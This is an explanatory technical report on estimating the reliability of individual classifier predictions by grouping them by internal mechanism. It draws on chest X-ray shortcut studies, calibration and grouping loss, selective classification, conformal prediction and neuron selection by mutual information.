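# Grouping a model's predictions by internal mechanism to find the reliable ones

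## Why one accuracy figure hides reliable and unreliable predictions

A classifier is a model that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of categories. Developers usually summarize its quality with one number, its accuracy, which is the share of test inputs it classifies correctly. Because accuracy is an average, a model with 90% accuracy may be right every time on four-fifths of its inputs and only half the time on the rest. A user relying on a single prediction needs to know which part it comes from. One family of methods addresses this by grouping predictions by mechanism, the internal computation that produced them. The share of correct answers in a group is then used to estimate the reliability of any new prediction that falls into it. Two simpler options are to rely on the model's output probabilities alone or to train a probe, a small classifier that learns to detect errors from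 the model's internal state.

### A pneumonia detector in three hospital systems

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) used 158,323 frontal chest X-rays from three American hospital systems: the National Institutes of Health Clinical Center (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, and a patient-care network at Indiana University. They reproduced CheXNet, an earlier neural network for detecting pneumonia, and trained one version on NIH images, one on Mount Sinai images, and one on both. They then tested each version on patients excluded from training. They measured performance by the AUC-ROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that the network scores a random X-ray with pneumonia above a random one without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

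| Training data | Tested at NIH | Tested at Mount Sinai | Tested on both, pooled | Tested at Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The network trained on pooled data scored 0.931 on the two hospitals' patients together (bottom row), but only 0.733 on the NIH patients and 0.805 on the Mount Sinai patients taken separately. Those separate scores are about the same as the single-hospital versions', so pooling improved only the combined score. Of the Mount Sinai X-rays, 34.2% carried a pneumonia label, against 1.2% at NIH, so a network that recognizes the hospital can already guess the diagnosis fairly well. Zech and colleagues found that ranking X-rays by hospital alone, without using the image, scored 0.861 on the pooled test. About 91% of the pneumonia cases came from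 Mount Sinai and about 80% of the other X-rays from NIH. Given a pair of one pneumonia and one non-pneumonia X-ray, ranking by hospital therefore gets the order right about 73% of the time and ties about 25% of the time. Counting ties as half gives roughly 0.86.

To test whether the difference in pneumonia prevalence had inflated the score, they built five cohorts of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. Each cohort had an overall pneumonia rate of 5%, and only the split between the hospitals varied. When the rate was 5% at each hospital, the network scored 0.739 on the pooled test and 0.732 at Indiana. When it was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, the network scored 0.899 on the pooled test and 0.641 at Indiana. This is fairly strong evidence that the imbalance inflated the pooled score, though the Indiana figures are less certain because that dataset had only 39 pneumonia cases.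 A poor score at a new hospital also does not prove that a network relied on a shortcut. *Mask of Truth* reports that models trained on medical images with the diseased region removed scored close to 0.5 on outside data, as expected if they relied on shortcuts, but models trained on only that region often did little better.

Zech and colleagues also trained a separate network to identify the hospital an X-ray came from, and it was right on 99.95% of NIH and 99.98% of Mount Sinai X-rays. They examined it with heatmaps, which shade the parts of an image that pushed the output up or down. On some images, the strongest contribution came from the corner, where a metal token that technicians place on the patient was visible. *NeuCEPT* (Vu, Nguyen and Thai, 2022) attributes this finding to the pneumonia network, but the heatmaps were made from the hospital network, and Zech and colleagues wrote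 only that models "can leverage" such features. The hospital could also be identified without the token. In a sample of 100 NIH X-rays, an average of about 36 of 49 image regions were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

The evidence for the disease networks themselves is more anecdotal. In a post about the study, *What are radiological deep learning models actually learning?*, Zech published heatmaps for individual patients. One X-ray received a 5% probability of pneumonia, which is low but put it at the 97.5th percentile of the dataset. The visible signs were in the lower right lung, where the heatmap was partly negative, and the largest positive contributions came from the lower edges of the frame. The prediction was right "even though it missed the actual imaging finding". On other X-rays, the lungs did contribute. A more direct test is to change the image.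 *RoentMod* describes a tool that adds one synthetic disease to a normal X-ray. Existing models then raised their predicted probability of other diseases too, although part of the effect may come from some diseases looking alike.

Heatmaps are only suggestive evidence, but together with the cohort experiment they support the premise that the rest of this report depends on. A network can give two patients the same output for different reasons, such as a patch in one patient's lung and the scanner used for the other.

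### What happens inside a network, and how to score it

A neural network consists of simple units, called neurons, arranged in successive layers. Each neuron multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable weights, adds up the products, and passes on the result, often after setting negative totals to zero. That result is the neuron's activation for that input. The list of all activations at one layer is a vector, and it is the network's internal representation of the input there. In one X-ray network of the type that Zech and colleagues used, the last stage before the output reduces an image to 1,024 numbers, from which a final layer computes a score for each of 14 findings.

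When exactly one category can be right, the standard way to turn such raw scores into probabilities is the softmax, which raises *e* to the power of each score and divides each result by their sum. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 become probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The usual confidence score is the largest of these, 0.67. When several findings can be present at once, the network converts each score *z* separately, using 1/(1 + *e*^−*z*), and counts a finding as present (a "flag") if its probability passes a threshold. The distance from the threshold, or margin, then works as a confidence score.

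None of this guarantees that 0.67 means a 67% chance of being right. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) trained two networks on NIH X-rays and tested them at Stanford and at two hospitals in Hanoi. Their convolutional network, the same type as in the 2018 study, raised 1,160 flags in Hanoi with a precision (the share of a group's predictions that are correct) of 0.434. When they kept only the half of those flags with the largest margins, a coverage (the share of predictions a user accepts) of 0.5, precision rose to 0.579.

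A model is well calibrated when its scores match how often its predictions are correct, so about 80 of 100 predictions with a score of 0.8 should be correct. A common summary of calibration is the slope of a calibration plot, which is ideally 1. In the tests by Zech and colleagues, the slope ranged from 0.047 to 10.4 depending on the pair of hospitals.

In research on reliability, AUC-ROC is instead the chance that a score ranks a randomly chosen correct prediction above a randomly chosen wrong one. If two correct predictions score 0.9 and 0.6 and two wrong ones score 0.7 and 0.3, three of the four correct-wrong pairs are in the right order, so the AUC-ROC is 0.75. A network that ranks patients well can still be poor at ranking its correct predictions above its wrong ones.

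Distribution shift is a difference between the inputs developers fitted a method on and the inputs someone uses it on, which are then called out-of-distribution. The change from 34.2% to 1.2% pneumonia is one example. Distribution shift can harm some measures of performance much more than others. At Stanford, the convolutional network still ranked patients with edema (fluid in the lungs) above others fairly well, with an AUC-ROC of 0.83 in the first sense. But with the threshold tuned at NIH, it detected only 0.8% of edema cases at Stanford, compared with 42.4% at NIH.

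### Three meanings of "same mechanism"

Grouping predictions by mechanism requires a rule for when two predictions share one, and researchers use at least three.

Vu and colleagues treat each prediction of a given class as the product of one of a few unobserved mechanisms. On their account, the mechanism determines the pattern of activations, so an algorithm that groups similar patterns can recover the mechanism. In their example, the class "goldfish" in the image classifier Inception-v3, some neurons respond to pictures of a shoal but not to pictures of a single fish, and others do the reverse. They have also grouped CheXNet's pneumonia predictions this way. The result depends on which neurons are compared. A network may detect patterns that are irrelevant to the class, so Vu and colleagues look for the neurons that carry the most information about the output.

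A stricter rule groups predictions only if the model produces them through the same causal steps. Similar activations are not enough to show this, so the researcher has to change a step and observe the output. In an interchange intervention, for instance, the researcher copies part of the network's internal state from its run on one input into its run on another. If the proposed step is real, the output should change as predicted.

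The third rule compares each new prediction with a reference set. Researchers pick inputs on which they trust the model and find an explanation for the resulting outputs, such as a subset of components that is enough to reproduce them. They then test whether the same explanation accounts for the new output, which doesn't require understanding what the components represent. Mechanistic anomaly detection uses this approach to try to catch outputs that a model produces for unusual reasons.

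These can disagree, as in an invented network that flags pneumonia if either of two detectors is on. The opacity detector responds to white patches in the lungs, and the label detector responds to the word PORTABLE on bedside scans. Several hundred other neurons respond to the distinctive background of bedside scans but don't affect the output. In the trusted set, every patient with a PORTABLE label happened to have pneumonia, so the explanation that fits there is "flag if either detector is on". The network now flags three new patients.

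| Patient | What sets off the flag | Group by similarity of all activations | Group by causal test | Trusted explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: opaque lungs, ordinary scan | Opacity | Ordinary scans | Opacity | Holds |
| B: clear lungs, bedside scan | PORTABLE label | Bedside scans | Label | Holds |
| C: opaque lungs, bedside scan, label out of frame | Opacity | Bedside scans | Opacity | Holds |

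Grouping by similarity puts B with C, because the background neurons outnumber everything else. The causal test puts A with C, because switching off the opacity detector removes their flags but not B's. The trusted explanation covers all three. If B is healthy, only the causal test puts the mistake in its own group. But the results of the other two methods depend on the researcher's choices. Similarity computed on the two detectors alone would give the same grouping as the causal test. A trusted set of ordinary scans would yield the explanation "flag if the opacity detector is on", which holds for A and C but not for B.

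### Unusual input, unusual computation, wrong answer

Many proposed safeguards use one property as a proxy for another. But an unusual input, an unusual computation and a wrong answer can each occur without the other two.

A model can be right about an unusual input. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) brightened the photographs in a standard test set. The network's accuracy fell from 93.7% on the originals to 80.4% at a brightness factor of 2. A monitor that rejected every brightened picture and accepted every original would therefore discard about four correct answers for each error it caught, and it would miss the network's errors on 6.3% of the originals. Guérin and colleagues conclude that researchers should judge monitors by the errors they catch, which seems right when the goal is to prevent errors.

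A network can also process an unusual input much as it processes familiar ones, and get it wrong. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs, for which it had no correct label. The dogs' internal representations largely overlapped with those of cats, because the training task had not required the features that distinguish the two. A standard measure of distance from the training representations separated the dogs from the familiar classes with an AUC-ROC of 0.537, barely above chance. Confidence can also mislead, because many ordinary photographs show several objects and leave a classifier uncertain which label to choose. Li and colleagues found that uncertainty scores distinguished these photographs from unfamiliar pictures with an AUC-ROC of only about 0.6.

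Other errors show nothing odd. Chapagai and colleagues measured how strongly each heatmap was concentrated on the chest. At NIH, where their convolutional network was trained, this measure ranked correct flags above wrong ones with an AUC-ROC of 0.484, no better than chance. The evidence for a confident false alarm lies in the chest, as it does for a true finding. However, a heatmap is a crude view of the computation. In this network, the full map summed over the image is proportional to the finding's score minus a constant, so it shows where the evidence lies but little about how the network arrived at it.

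In the remaining combination, the input is ordinary, the computation is unusual and the answer is right. Zech's patient, whose pneumonia the model predicted from the edges of the frame, would be an example if the model based most other pneumonia predictions at that hospital on the lungs. A mechanism-based monitor would flag this prediction. Users may differ on whether that is a false alarm, because the answer was right for this patient but the same computation could fail at a hospital with different scanners.

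### What each kind of study can show

Statistical theory can establish what a grouping guarantees about a new prediction, and under which assumptions, before anyone examines a network. Observing trained models can reveal groups with very different precision, but not whether the pattern that defines a group influenced the output. For example, in *What Do Medical Vision-Language Models Learn in Radiology?*, Bouaziz, Chebouba and Himeur (2026) recovered hints of an X-ray's source from the internal representations of models that combine images and text. They had only folder-like metadata, not verified hospital labels, and a model may not use all the information in its representations.

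When experimenters deliberately train a mechanism into a model, they know the correct grouping of its predictions and can check whether a method finds it. However, a mechanism planted this way may be easier to find than one that arose on its own. Causal interventions can show that a component affects the output, but checking whether the predictions that depend on it are correct requires labeled cases.

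Only a direct comparison shows whether any of this improves on the confidence score a user already has. Chapagai and colleagues ran one for heatmaps. They fitted an error detector to NIH data using the margin and how well the network's predictions for an image and its mirror image agreed, then added the heatmap measure. Adding it never raised the detector's AUC-ROC by more than 0.011. It made the convolutional network's detector worse on the Hanoi data, because chest-centered heatmaps were associated with slightly more errors in the NIH data but fewer in the Hanoi data.

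## What a grouping can guarantee about a single prediction

How much a user gains from a separate reliability figure for each group is a statistical question, and the answer is the same whether the predictions are grouped by mechanism, confidence score or hospital.

### How much better the estimates become

If a user states a reliability *r* for a prediction, the squared error is (*r* − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 if the prediction is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The average of this error over many predictions is the Brier score, which is lowest in expectation when every stated *r* equals the prediction's true chance of being correct.

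If a share *p* of all predictions is correct and the user states *p* every time, the expected squared error is *p*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *p*)*p*², which simplifies to *p*(1 − *p*). Now let group *i* contain a share *wᵢ* of the predictions and have precision *pᵢ*, so that *p* = Σ *wᵢpᵢ*. If the user states *pᵢ* for each prediction in group *i*, the expected error is Σ *wᵢpᵢ*(1 − *pᵢ*). The improvement is the difference between the two:

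*p*(1 − *p*) − Σ *wᵢpᵢ*(1 − *pᵢ*) = Σ *wᵢpᵢ*² − *p*² = Σ *wᵢ*(*pᵢ* − *p*)²

The last expression is the variance of precision between groups. It is zero when all groups have the same precision, so a grouping can separate mechanisms perfectly and still not improve the reliability estimates.

If 600 of 1,000 predictions come from a group with 95% precision and 400 from a group with 55%, overall precision is 79%. Assigning every prediction 79% confidence gives an expected squared error of 0.79 × 0.21 = 0.166. Assigning each prediction its group's precision instead gives 0.6 × 0.0475 + 0.4 × 0.2475 = 0.128. The improvement of 0.038 equals the variance in precision between the groups, 0.6 × 0.16² + 0.4 × 0.24².

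But most models also supply a confidence score, and a grouping has to improve on that too. If the network had given every prediction in the strong group a confidence of 0.95 and every prediction in the weak group 0.55, the score alone would have reduced the error to 0.128, and the grouping would have added nothing despite the 40-point gap between the groups. A grouping helps only if, among predictions with the same confidence, precision differs between groups.

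*Beyond calibration* (Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux, 2022) gives the example of a classifier that assigns some patients a cancer risk of 0.6. If 60% of them have cancer, the classifier is well calibrated. But everyone in one subgroup could have cancer, and only 20% of the other. The subgroups must be equally large for the average to be 60%, and predicting each subgroup's own rate would cut the mean squared error from 0.24 to 0.08.

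This hidden variation is called grouping loss. A model's expected squared error has three parts: calibration loss, from scores that are too high or too low on average; grouping loss, from different true chances behind the same score; and irreducible loss, from outcomes that the input doesn't fully determine. Ordinary recalibration replaces each score with the observed success rate at that score. This can remove calibration loss but not grouping loss, because predictions with the same score still get the same new score.

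Perez-Lebel and colleagues estimated how large this grouping loss is in practice. They used a decision tree, which splits data by a series of yes-or-no questions, to divide predictions of similar confidence into regions based on the network's internal representations just before its output. They then compared how often predictions in each region were correct. They tested 15 image classifiers trained on ordinary photographs. On 30,000 paintings, toys, tattoos and other renditions of the same kinds of object, most of the networks had substantial grouping loss, even after recalibration. One recalibrated network, ConvNeXt Tiny, was strongly overconfident in one region and underconfident in another. On ordinary photographs, they found little or no grouping loss. A language model that assigned topics to questions also had grouping loss on five unfamiliar topics, but there was no evidence of it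 on the five topics used in training.

This is encouraging for methods based on internal states, because the regions came from the networks' own representations. It also suggests that grouping helps most on unfamiliar inputs, where earlier precision measurements are least reliable. But the method gives only a lower bound, so even when the estimate is low, a better grouping could still find something.

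Average improvement can also understate how much a grouping helps a small group. In *Reconfidencing LLM Uncertainty from the Grouping Loss Perspective*, Chen, Perez-Lebel and colleagues (2024) asked Mistral-7B, a small language model from 2023, for the birth dates of about 5,000 people. They scored its confidence by how well its repeated answers agreed. The scores were close to calibrated overall and satisfactory for Americans and French people, but very poor for almost all Indian and Chinese people. Yet in their main test on birth dates, the estimated grouping loss was only about 2% of the Brier score. One likely reason is that the formula weights each group by its size, so a large error for a few people barely changes the average. The estimate may also be too low. To correct the scores, Chen and colleagues recalibrated each group separately.

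### When the mix of inputs changes

Suppose the model in the worked example moves to a site where the weak group makes up 70% of predictions instead of 40%. Overall precision falls to 0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.55, or 67%, so a user who still quotes 79% overstates it by 12 points. If precision within each group stays the same, the 95% and 55% figures remain correct, and the user can calculate the new overall precision without checking any answers, by counting how many predictions fall into each group.

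That assumption can fail because a group is a mixture of predictions that differ in reliability. If half of the weak group has 90% precision and half has 20%, the group averages 55%. At a site where the less precise kind makes up three-quarters of the group, the average drops to 37.5%, and the user can't detect the drop from the grouping.

A group's precision can also change when the mechanism works exactly as before. For example, a network that detects lung opacities equally well everywhere might flag 80% of patients with pneumonia and 10% of the others. At the pneumonia rates in Zech and colleagues' data, about 81% of its flags would be correct at Mount Sinai (34.2% pneumonia) and about 9% at NIH (1.2%). Grouping by mechanism gives some reason to expect stable precision, because it removes one source of change, but the base rate (how common the condition is) also has to be stable.

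The same arithmetic applies to an error detector, such as one that flags 90% of wrong answers and 10% of correct ones.

| Per 1,000 answers | Half are wrong | 5% are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers with an alarm | 450 | 45 |
| Correct answers with an alarm | 50 | 95 |
| Share of alarms that are justified | 90% | 32% |
| Error rate among answers without an alarm | 10% | 0.6% |

The detector has the same AUC-ROC in both columns because that measure does not depend on the proportion of answers that are wrong. A high AUC-ROC on a test set with equal numbers of correct and wrong answers is therefore a poor guide to how many alarms will be false in use. A detector can still be useful when most of its alarms are false. In the right-hand column, the detector lowers the error rate from 5% to 0.6%, but it also withholds 95 correct answers per 1,000.

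### Withholding the less reliable predictions

Selective prediction, or classification with a reject option, uses a reliability estimate to decide which predictions to withhold. Chow (1957) studied machines that read printed characters and assigned separate weights to errors, rejections and correct readings. *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) describes the best possible rejection rule, which is to abstain when the chance of being correct falls below a threshold set by those weights. Under this rule, the error rate can be calculated from how the rejection rate changes with the threshold. A real network's probabilities are rarely accurate enough for this calculation, so its developers need labeled cases, meaning predictions that someone has checked.

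Withholding more predictions usually lowers the error rate among the rest. El-Yaniv and Wiener summarized this trade-off in 2010 with the risk-coverage curve, which plots the error rate among accepted predictions against coverage, the fraction of predictions accepted. *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) distinguishes two ways to choose a point on the curve. A user can set the highest tolerable error rate and accept as many predictions as possible, or set the coverage and minimize the error rate.

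In the worked example, accepting every prediction gives a 21% error rate, and accepting only the strong group gives 5% at a coverage of 0.6. A user who tolerates a 10% error rate could accept the strong group and about 86 predictions from the weak one. But the grouping gives no basis for choosing those 86, so the user would have to pick them at random or rank the weak group by confidence.

*Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) presents an algorithm that finds a confidence cutoff above which the error rate is guaranteed to stay below a target, except for a permitted chance of failure. The algorithm ranks labeled cases by confidence, tries a cutoff, and uses the number of errors above it to calculate an upper bound on the true error rate. If the bound is below the target, it tries a lower cutoff, which accepts more predictions. Otherwise, it tries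 a higher one. A search over 5,000 cases takes 13 steps. Each step is another chance for a lucky sample to make a cutoff look better than it is, so the algorithm divides the permitted chance of failure equally among the steps.

The method was applied to a network that sorted small photographs into ten categories with 93.5% accuracy. About 5,000 images were used to choose the cutoffs and another 5,000 to test them, with an allowed 0.1% chance that a bound would fail.

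| Target error rate | Guaranteed bound | Error rate on test images | Coverage on test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.99% | 0.92% | 78.6% |
| 2% | 1.99% | 1.49% | 84.7% |
| 5% | 4.91% | 4.86% | 96.0% |

The guarantee assumes that new inputs come from the same distribution as the labeled ones, but it works with any score that ranks predictions. A poor score reduces coverage at a given error rate. On ImageNet, a larger set of photographs, Geifman and El-Yaniv accepted 60% of predictions and found an error rate of 10% when they ranked by the largest softmax probability, but over 20% when they ranked by how much the output varied as they randomly switched off neurons. The same algorithm could use a score based on mechanisms, and the test would be whether that score allows more coverage at the same error rate.

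### A guarantee for each group

A model can have a 1% error rate across all accepted predictions and a 20% error rate in one subgroup of them. Conformal prediction is a family of methods that can give a separate guarantee for each group. These methods return a set of possible answers that contains the correct one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. Statisticians call this probability coverage, but this section calls it the "hit rate" to avoid confusion with the share of predictions a user accepts.

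The version for groups is Mondrian conformal prediction, named after the painter whose canvases consist of separate rectangles. As *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact* (2024) describes it, the method simply splits the labeled data by group and runs the ordinary procedure on each part:

1. Set aside labeled cases that played no part in training, and sort them into groups by a rule fixed in advance.
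2. Give each case a score for how badly the network did on it, such as 1 minus the probability it gave to the correct category.
3. In a group of *n* cases, arrange the scores from lowest to highest. Multiply *n* + 1 by the desired hit rate, round up, and take the score at that position as the group's threshold. With 32 cases and a hit rate of 90%, this is the 30th score.
4. For a new input, find its group and return every category whose score would be at or below that group's threshold.

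The proof requires only that the new case and the labeled cases in its group are exchangeable, meaning that every order of arrival is equally likely. The new case's score is then equally likely to have any rank among the 33 scores. It falls at or below the threshold for 30 of those ranks, so the hit rate is 30/33, or 90.9%. Ties between scores can only raise this rate. The result holds however bad the network is and however the groups are chosen, although a bad network produces larger sets.

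The method is less useful for small groups. With fewer than nine labeled cases and a target of 90%, the position in step 3 lies beyond the end of the list, so the method has to return every category. In *Socio-Conformal Calibration in Complex Survey Data* (2026), the smallest group had 32 cases and the largest 355. By the paper's formula, the hit rates for these groups are 90.9% and 90.2%. The paper gives 93.0% and 90.3% as the lowest rates, but under the formula those are upper limits.

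The larger problem is that these rates are averages over all the labeled samples a researcher might have drawn. With any one sample of 32, the group's actual hit rate is typically about 5 points from the average, compared with under 2 points for a sample of 355. *A Few Observations on Sample-Conditional Coverage in Conformal Prediction* (2025) bounds how far a group can fall short with one sample, for a related method. The bound is inversely proportional to the group's share of inputs, so it is ten times as loose for a group with 5% of the inputs as for one with 50%.

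A set with only one category is also easy to misread. Suppose half of a group's sets contain one category, which is correct 80% of the time, and the other half contain every category and so are always right. The hit rate is 90%, as promised, but a user who acts only on the single answers will be wrong 20% of the time. To judge how reliable a single answer is, the user still has to estimate the group's precision by counting.

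*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) covers a more general case, in which the group can depend on the correct answer as well as the input. A hospital could then require a hit rate of 90% both among patients with pneumonia and among those without. Because the correct answer for a new patient is unknown, the method checks each possible answer against the threshold for the group the patient would belong to if that answer were correct.

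### Why guarantees stop short of the single input

A patient would prefer a guarantee for people exactly like them. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who predicts a range for how far a drug will lower a patient's blood pressure. If the ranges are right for 95% of patients on average, they could still be wrong for every patient under 25, as long as they are right often enough for older patients. A stronger guarantee would give each patient's range a 95% chance of being right, given their age, history and symptoms.

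Earlier work by Vovk and by Lei and Wasserman had shown that no useful method meets this requirement for every possible distribution of data. When inputs vary continuously, the exact combination of features the doctor sees has almost certainly never occurred before. Without assumptions about the distribution, outcomes at that point could be completely different from outcomes at neighboring points. To meet the requirement despite this possibility, a method must return ranges of infinite expected length at almost every such point.

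Barber and colleagues tried a weaker requirement, that the 95% must hold for every subgroup that makes up at least 10% of patients, however it is defined. One crude way to meet it is to use ranges that are right for 99.5% of all patients. Even if all the misses (0.5% of patients) fell into the same tenth of the population, the miss rate there would be 5%. But these ranges are much wider than 95% ranges. The paper's main theorem is that, for continuous inputs, no method can do substantially better.

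The result depends on requiring a guarantee for every subgroup at once. Guarantees are still possible for a fixed list of groups, such as men under 25 and men aged 25 to 35. They are also possible for some infinite families of groups, such as all sets of patients within some distance of a given patient, if the family is simple enough relative to the amount of data. Methods that assume outcomes change smoothly with the input can approach a guarantee for each patient as the data grow, but only if the assumption is true.

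Similar limits apply to probabilities. According to *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025), several papers have proved impossibility results for estimating the average outcome at a single input. If a correct prediction counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, that average is the chance that the prediction is correct. So a method for estimating the reliability of a single prediction either reports an average over a group or relies on an assumption about how similar inputs behave.

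### How many labeled cases a group needs

To estimate a precision *p* to within a margin *h* with 95% confidence, a researcher needs about 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*)/*h*² labeled cases drawn at random from the group. With a margin of 5 points, a precision near 90% requires about 138 cases. A precision near 55% requires about 380, because the variance *p*(1 − *p*) is largest at 50%. Narrowing the margin to 2 points at 90% takes about 860.

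Claims of very high reliability require larger samples. If the true error rate were 1%, a sample of *m* cases would contain no errors with probability 0.99^*m*, which falls below 5% at *m* = 299. About 300 error-free cases are therefore enough to claim with 95% confidence that the error rate is under 1%. This is the zero-error case of the bound that Geifman and El-Yaniv used. A single error raises the requirement to about 473 cases. At the 99.9% confidence they chose, even an error-free sample would need about 690.

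Ten groups at 90% precision need 138 cases each, or 1,380 in total. For all ten margins to hold at once with 95% confidence, each group needs about 284. Rare groups take more work if the researcher labels predictions at random. To get 138 cases from a group that contains 5% of predictions, they have to check about 2,760. If the rule for grouping by mechanism needs no labels, the researcher can avoid most of this work by sorting the predictions first and then checking a sample from each group.

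All these counts assume that the researcher fixed the groups before looking at the labels. Suppose 1,000 predictions each have a 79% chance of being correct, and someone divides them at random into 50 groups of 20. There is about a 95% probability that at least one group will have 19 or 20 correct answers, an apparent precision of 95% or more. Using each group's own precision instead of the overall one will seem to lower the squared error by about 0.008 on these data, but will raise it by about the same amount on new data.

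Perez-Lebel and colleagues prove that the direct estimate of the improvement is biased upward in this way, and they derive a correction. They also fitted the decision tree on one half of the data and measured precision on the other half, because a tree fitted to the labels will find regions that look good by chance. Clustering without labels avoids this problem unless the researcher tries ten clusterings and reports the one with the largest differences in precision.

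A similar error arises when researchers compare a grouping with confidence scores, because they usually put predictions with similar scores into bins. If one bin runs from 0.5 to 1, two groups within it may differ in precision only because one has mostly high scores and the other mostly low ones. The grouping then seems to add information that the score already contained. Perez-Lebel and colleagues subtract an estimate of this effect and recommend a reasonably large number of bins, such as 15.

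### One prediction belongs to many groups

Even with unlimited labels for every group on a list, someone has to decide which group's figure applies to the case at hand. Recall patient C from the invented network in the previous section, whose lungs were opaque and whose X-ray was a bedside scan. Suppose the network has flagged 1,000 earlier patients, with these results:

| Group that includes patient C | Flags | Correct | Precision |
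|---|---|---|---|
| All flags | 1,000 | 790 | 79% |
| Flags set off by opacity | 600 | 570 | 95% |
| Flags on bedside scans | 500 | 300 | 60% |
| Flags set off by opacity on bedside scans | 100 | 80 | 80% |

All four figures correctly describe their groups, but they give patient C four different reliabilities. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. It is most obvious for frequentists, who define probability as how often something happens in a class of cases, and many have considered it fatal to their view. Hájek argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that the other main interpretations of probability also face versions of it, including the one that treats probabilities as degrees of belief. Redefining "reliability" is therefore unlikely to remove the problem.

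The usual advice is to take the narrowest group that still has enough cases. Here, that is the last row, which uses both facts about patient C. But it has only 100 cases, so its 80% precision has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points. The researcher could divide these cases further by age, scanner and hospital. Each division would make the group more like patient C but its precision less certain, until the group contained only patient C and no past cases remained from which to calculate precision.

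In the table, grouping by mechanism alone gives 95%, which is 15 points too high for opacity flags on bedside scans. Predictions can also be grouped by mechanism in more than one way, because researchers can describe the same computation coarsely or finely and use different rules for deciding when two predictions share a mechanism. Advocates of mechanism-based methods could still argue that mechanism is a better basis for a group than age or scanner type because it concerns how the model arrived at the answer. That argument is reasonable when the alternative is an arbitrary grouping.

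Mondrian conformal prediction requires each case to belong to exactly one group. *Conformal Prediction With Conditional Guarantees* (2023) presents a method that can account for several overlapping groups at once. *Kandinsky Conformal Prediction* (2025) also allows fractional membership when the attribute that defines a group is unobserved. That could suit groups based on mechanisms, which researchers often have to infer with some uncertainty.

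For probability estimates, Perez-Lebel and colleagues point to multicalibration, which Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced in 2018. It extends calibration to every subgroup that an efficient procedure can identify. In practice, a researcher specifies a family of groups and adjusts the estimates until they match the observed results in each group.

Estimates can match the precision of two overlapping groups on average and still be wrong for the predictions in both. Suppose the user starts from the mechanism figures, 95% for opacity flags and 55% for the 400 others, all of which are bedside scans. The average estimate for bedside scans is then 63%, but their true precision is 60%. Lowering every bedside estimate by 3 points corrects this and leaves the opacity group's average at 94.5%, close to its true 95%. But patient C's estimate is now 92%, 12 points above the 80% precision of opacity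 flags on bedside scans.

The researcher can fix this by adding the overlap to the list of groups. Disagreement between the existing figures is a sign that it belongs there. If one grouping gives 95% and another 60% for the same set of predictions, at most one can be right. About 60 labeled cases from the overlap would be enough to estimate its precision to within 10 points and rule out both figures.

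## Clustering the internal activity of trained image classifiers

A researcher can estimate precision for any group defined in advance, and clustering algorithms can define these groups from the network's own behavior. The researcher records some internal quantity for many images, has an algorithm group similar records, and only then checks the labels. This avoids having to guess beforehand which shortcuts the network learned. However, the correct grouping is unknown for a network trained in the ordinary way, so it is hard to tell whether the clusters correspond to mechanisms.

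### Choosing which neurons to compare

In the invented pneumonia network, background neurons that didn't affect the output dominated any comparison of all activations. To avoid this problem, Vu and colleagues' method, NeuCEPT, first selects "critical neurons" and then clusters predictions using only those neurons.

The selection relies on mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. It is zero when the two are independent. Let *Y* be the network's raw score for the class of interest. The ideal procedure works backward from *Y*:

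1. In the last layer before the output, find the set of neurons whose activations have the most mutual information with *Y*.
2. In the layer before that, find the set with the most mutual information with the neurons just chosen.
3. Repeat until the first layer.

*Zₗ*(*S*) denotes the activations of a set of neurons *S* at layer *l*. The chosen set *Sₗ* maximizes *I*(*Zₗ*(*S*); *Zₗ₊₁*(*Sₗ₊₁*)), subject to a limit on the set's complexity. Without this limit, the whole layer would always be a solution.

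Vu and colleagues prove that this problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves large cases efficiently. They reformulate it using the Markov blanket, the smallest set of neurons in a layer such that, once their activations are known, the rest of the layer carries no further information about the target. In the invented network, the blanket of the output consists of the opacity detector and the label detector. The background neurons look informative on their own because bedside scans often carry the label, but they add no information once the two detectors' activations are known.

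Finding the blanket of a whole set of neurons is also impractical, so NeuCEPT looks for the blanket of *Y* alone, separately at each layer. The set from the backward procedure contains all the information needed to determine *Y*, so it must include the smallest set that does. If nine of ten selected neurons belong to the blanket of *Y*, those nine also belong to the backward procedure's set, and at least 90% of the selected neurons are therefore critical. The search can still miss other critical neurons.

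Vu and colleagues use "precision guarantee" to refer to that share. The guarantee limits how many irrelevant neurons enter the list, on average, but does not cover how many pneumonia predictions are correct.

They search for the blanket with Model-X knockoffs, a statistical method that Candès and colleagues introduced in 2016. The method generates a synthetic copy of each neuron, which has the same statistical relationships to the other neurons but no additional connection to the output. It then estimates how important each neuron is to the output and subtracts the same estimate for its copy. For an irrelevant neuron, this difference is equally likely to be positive or negative, so the number of large negative differences estimates how many of the large positive ones are due to chance. If 50 neurons have a difference above some positive threshold and 19 have a negative difference of more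 than that size, the estimated share of false selections is (1 + 19)/50, or 40%. The method uses the lowest threshold that keeps this estimate within a permitted limit.

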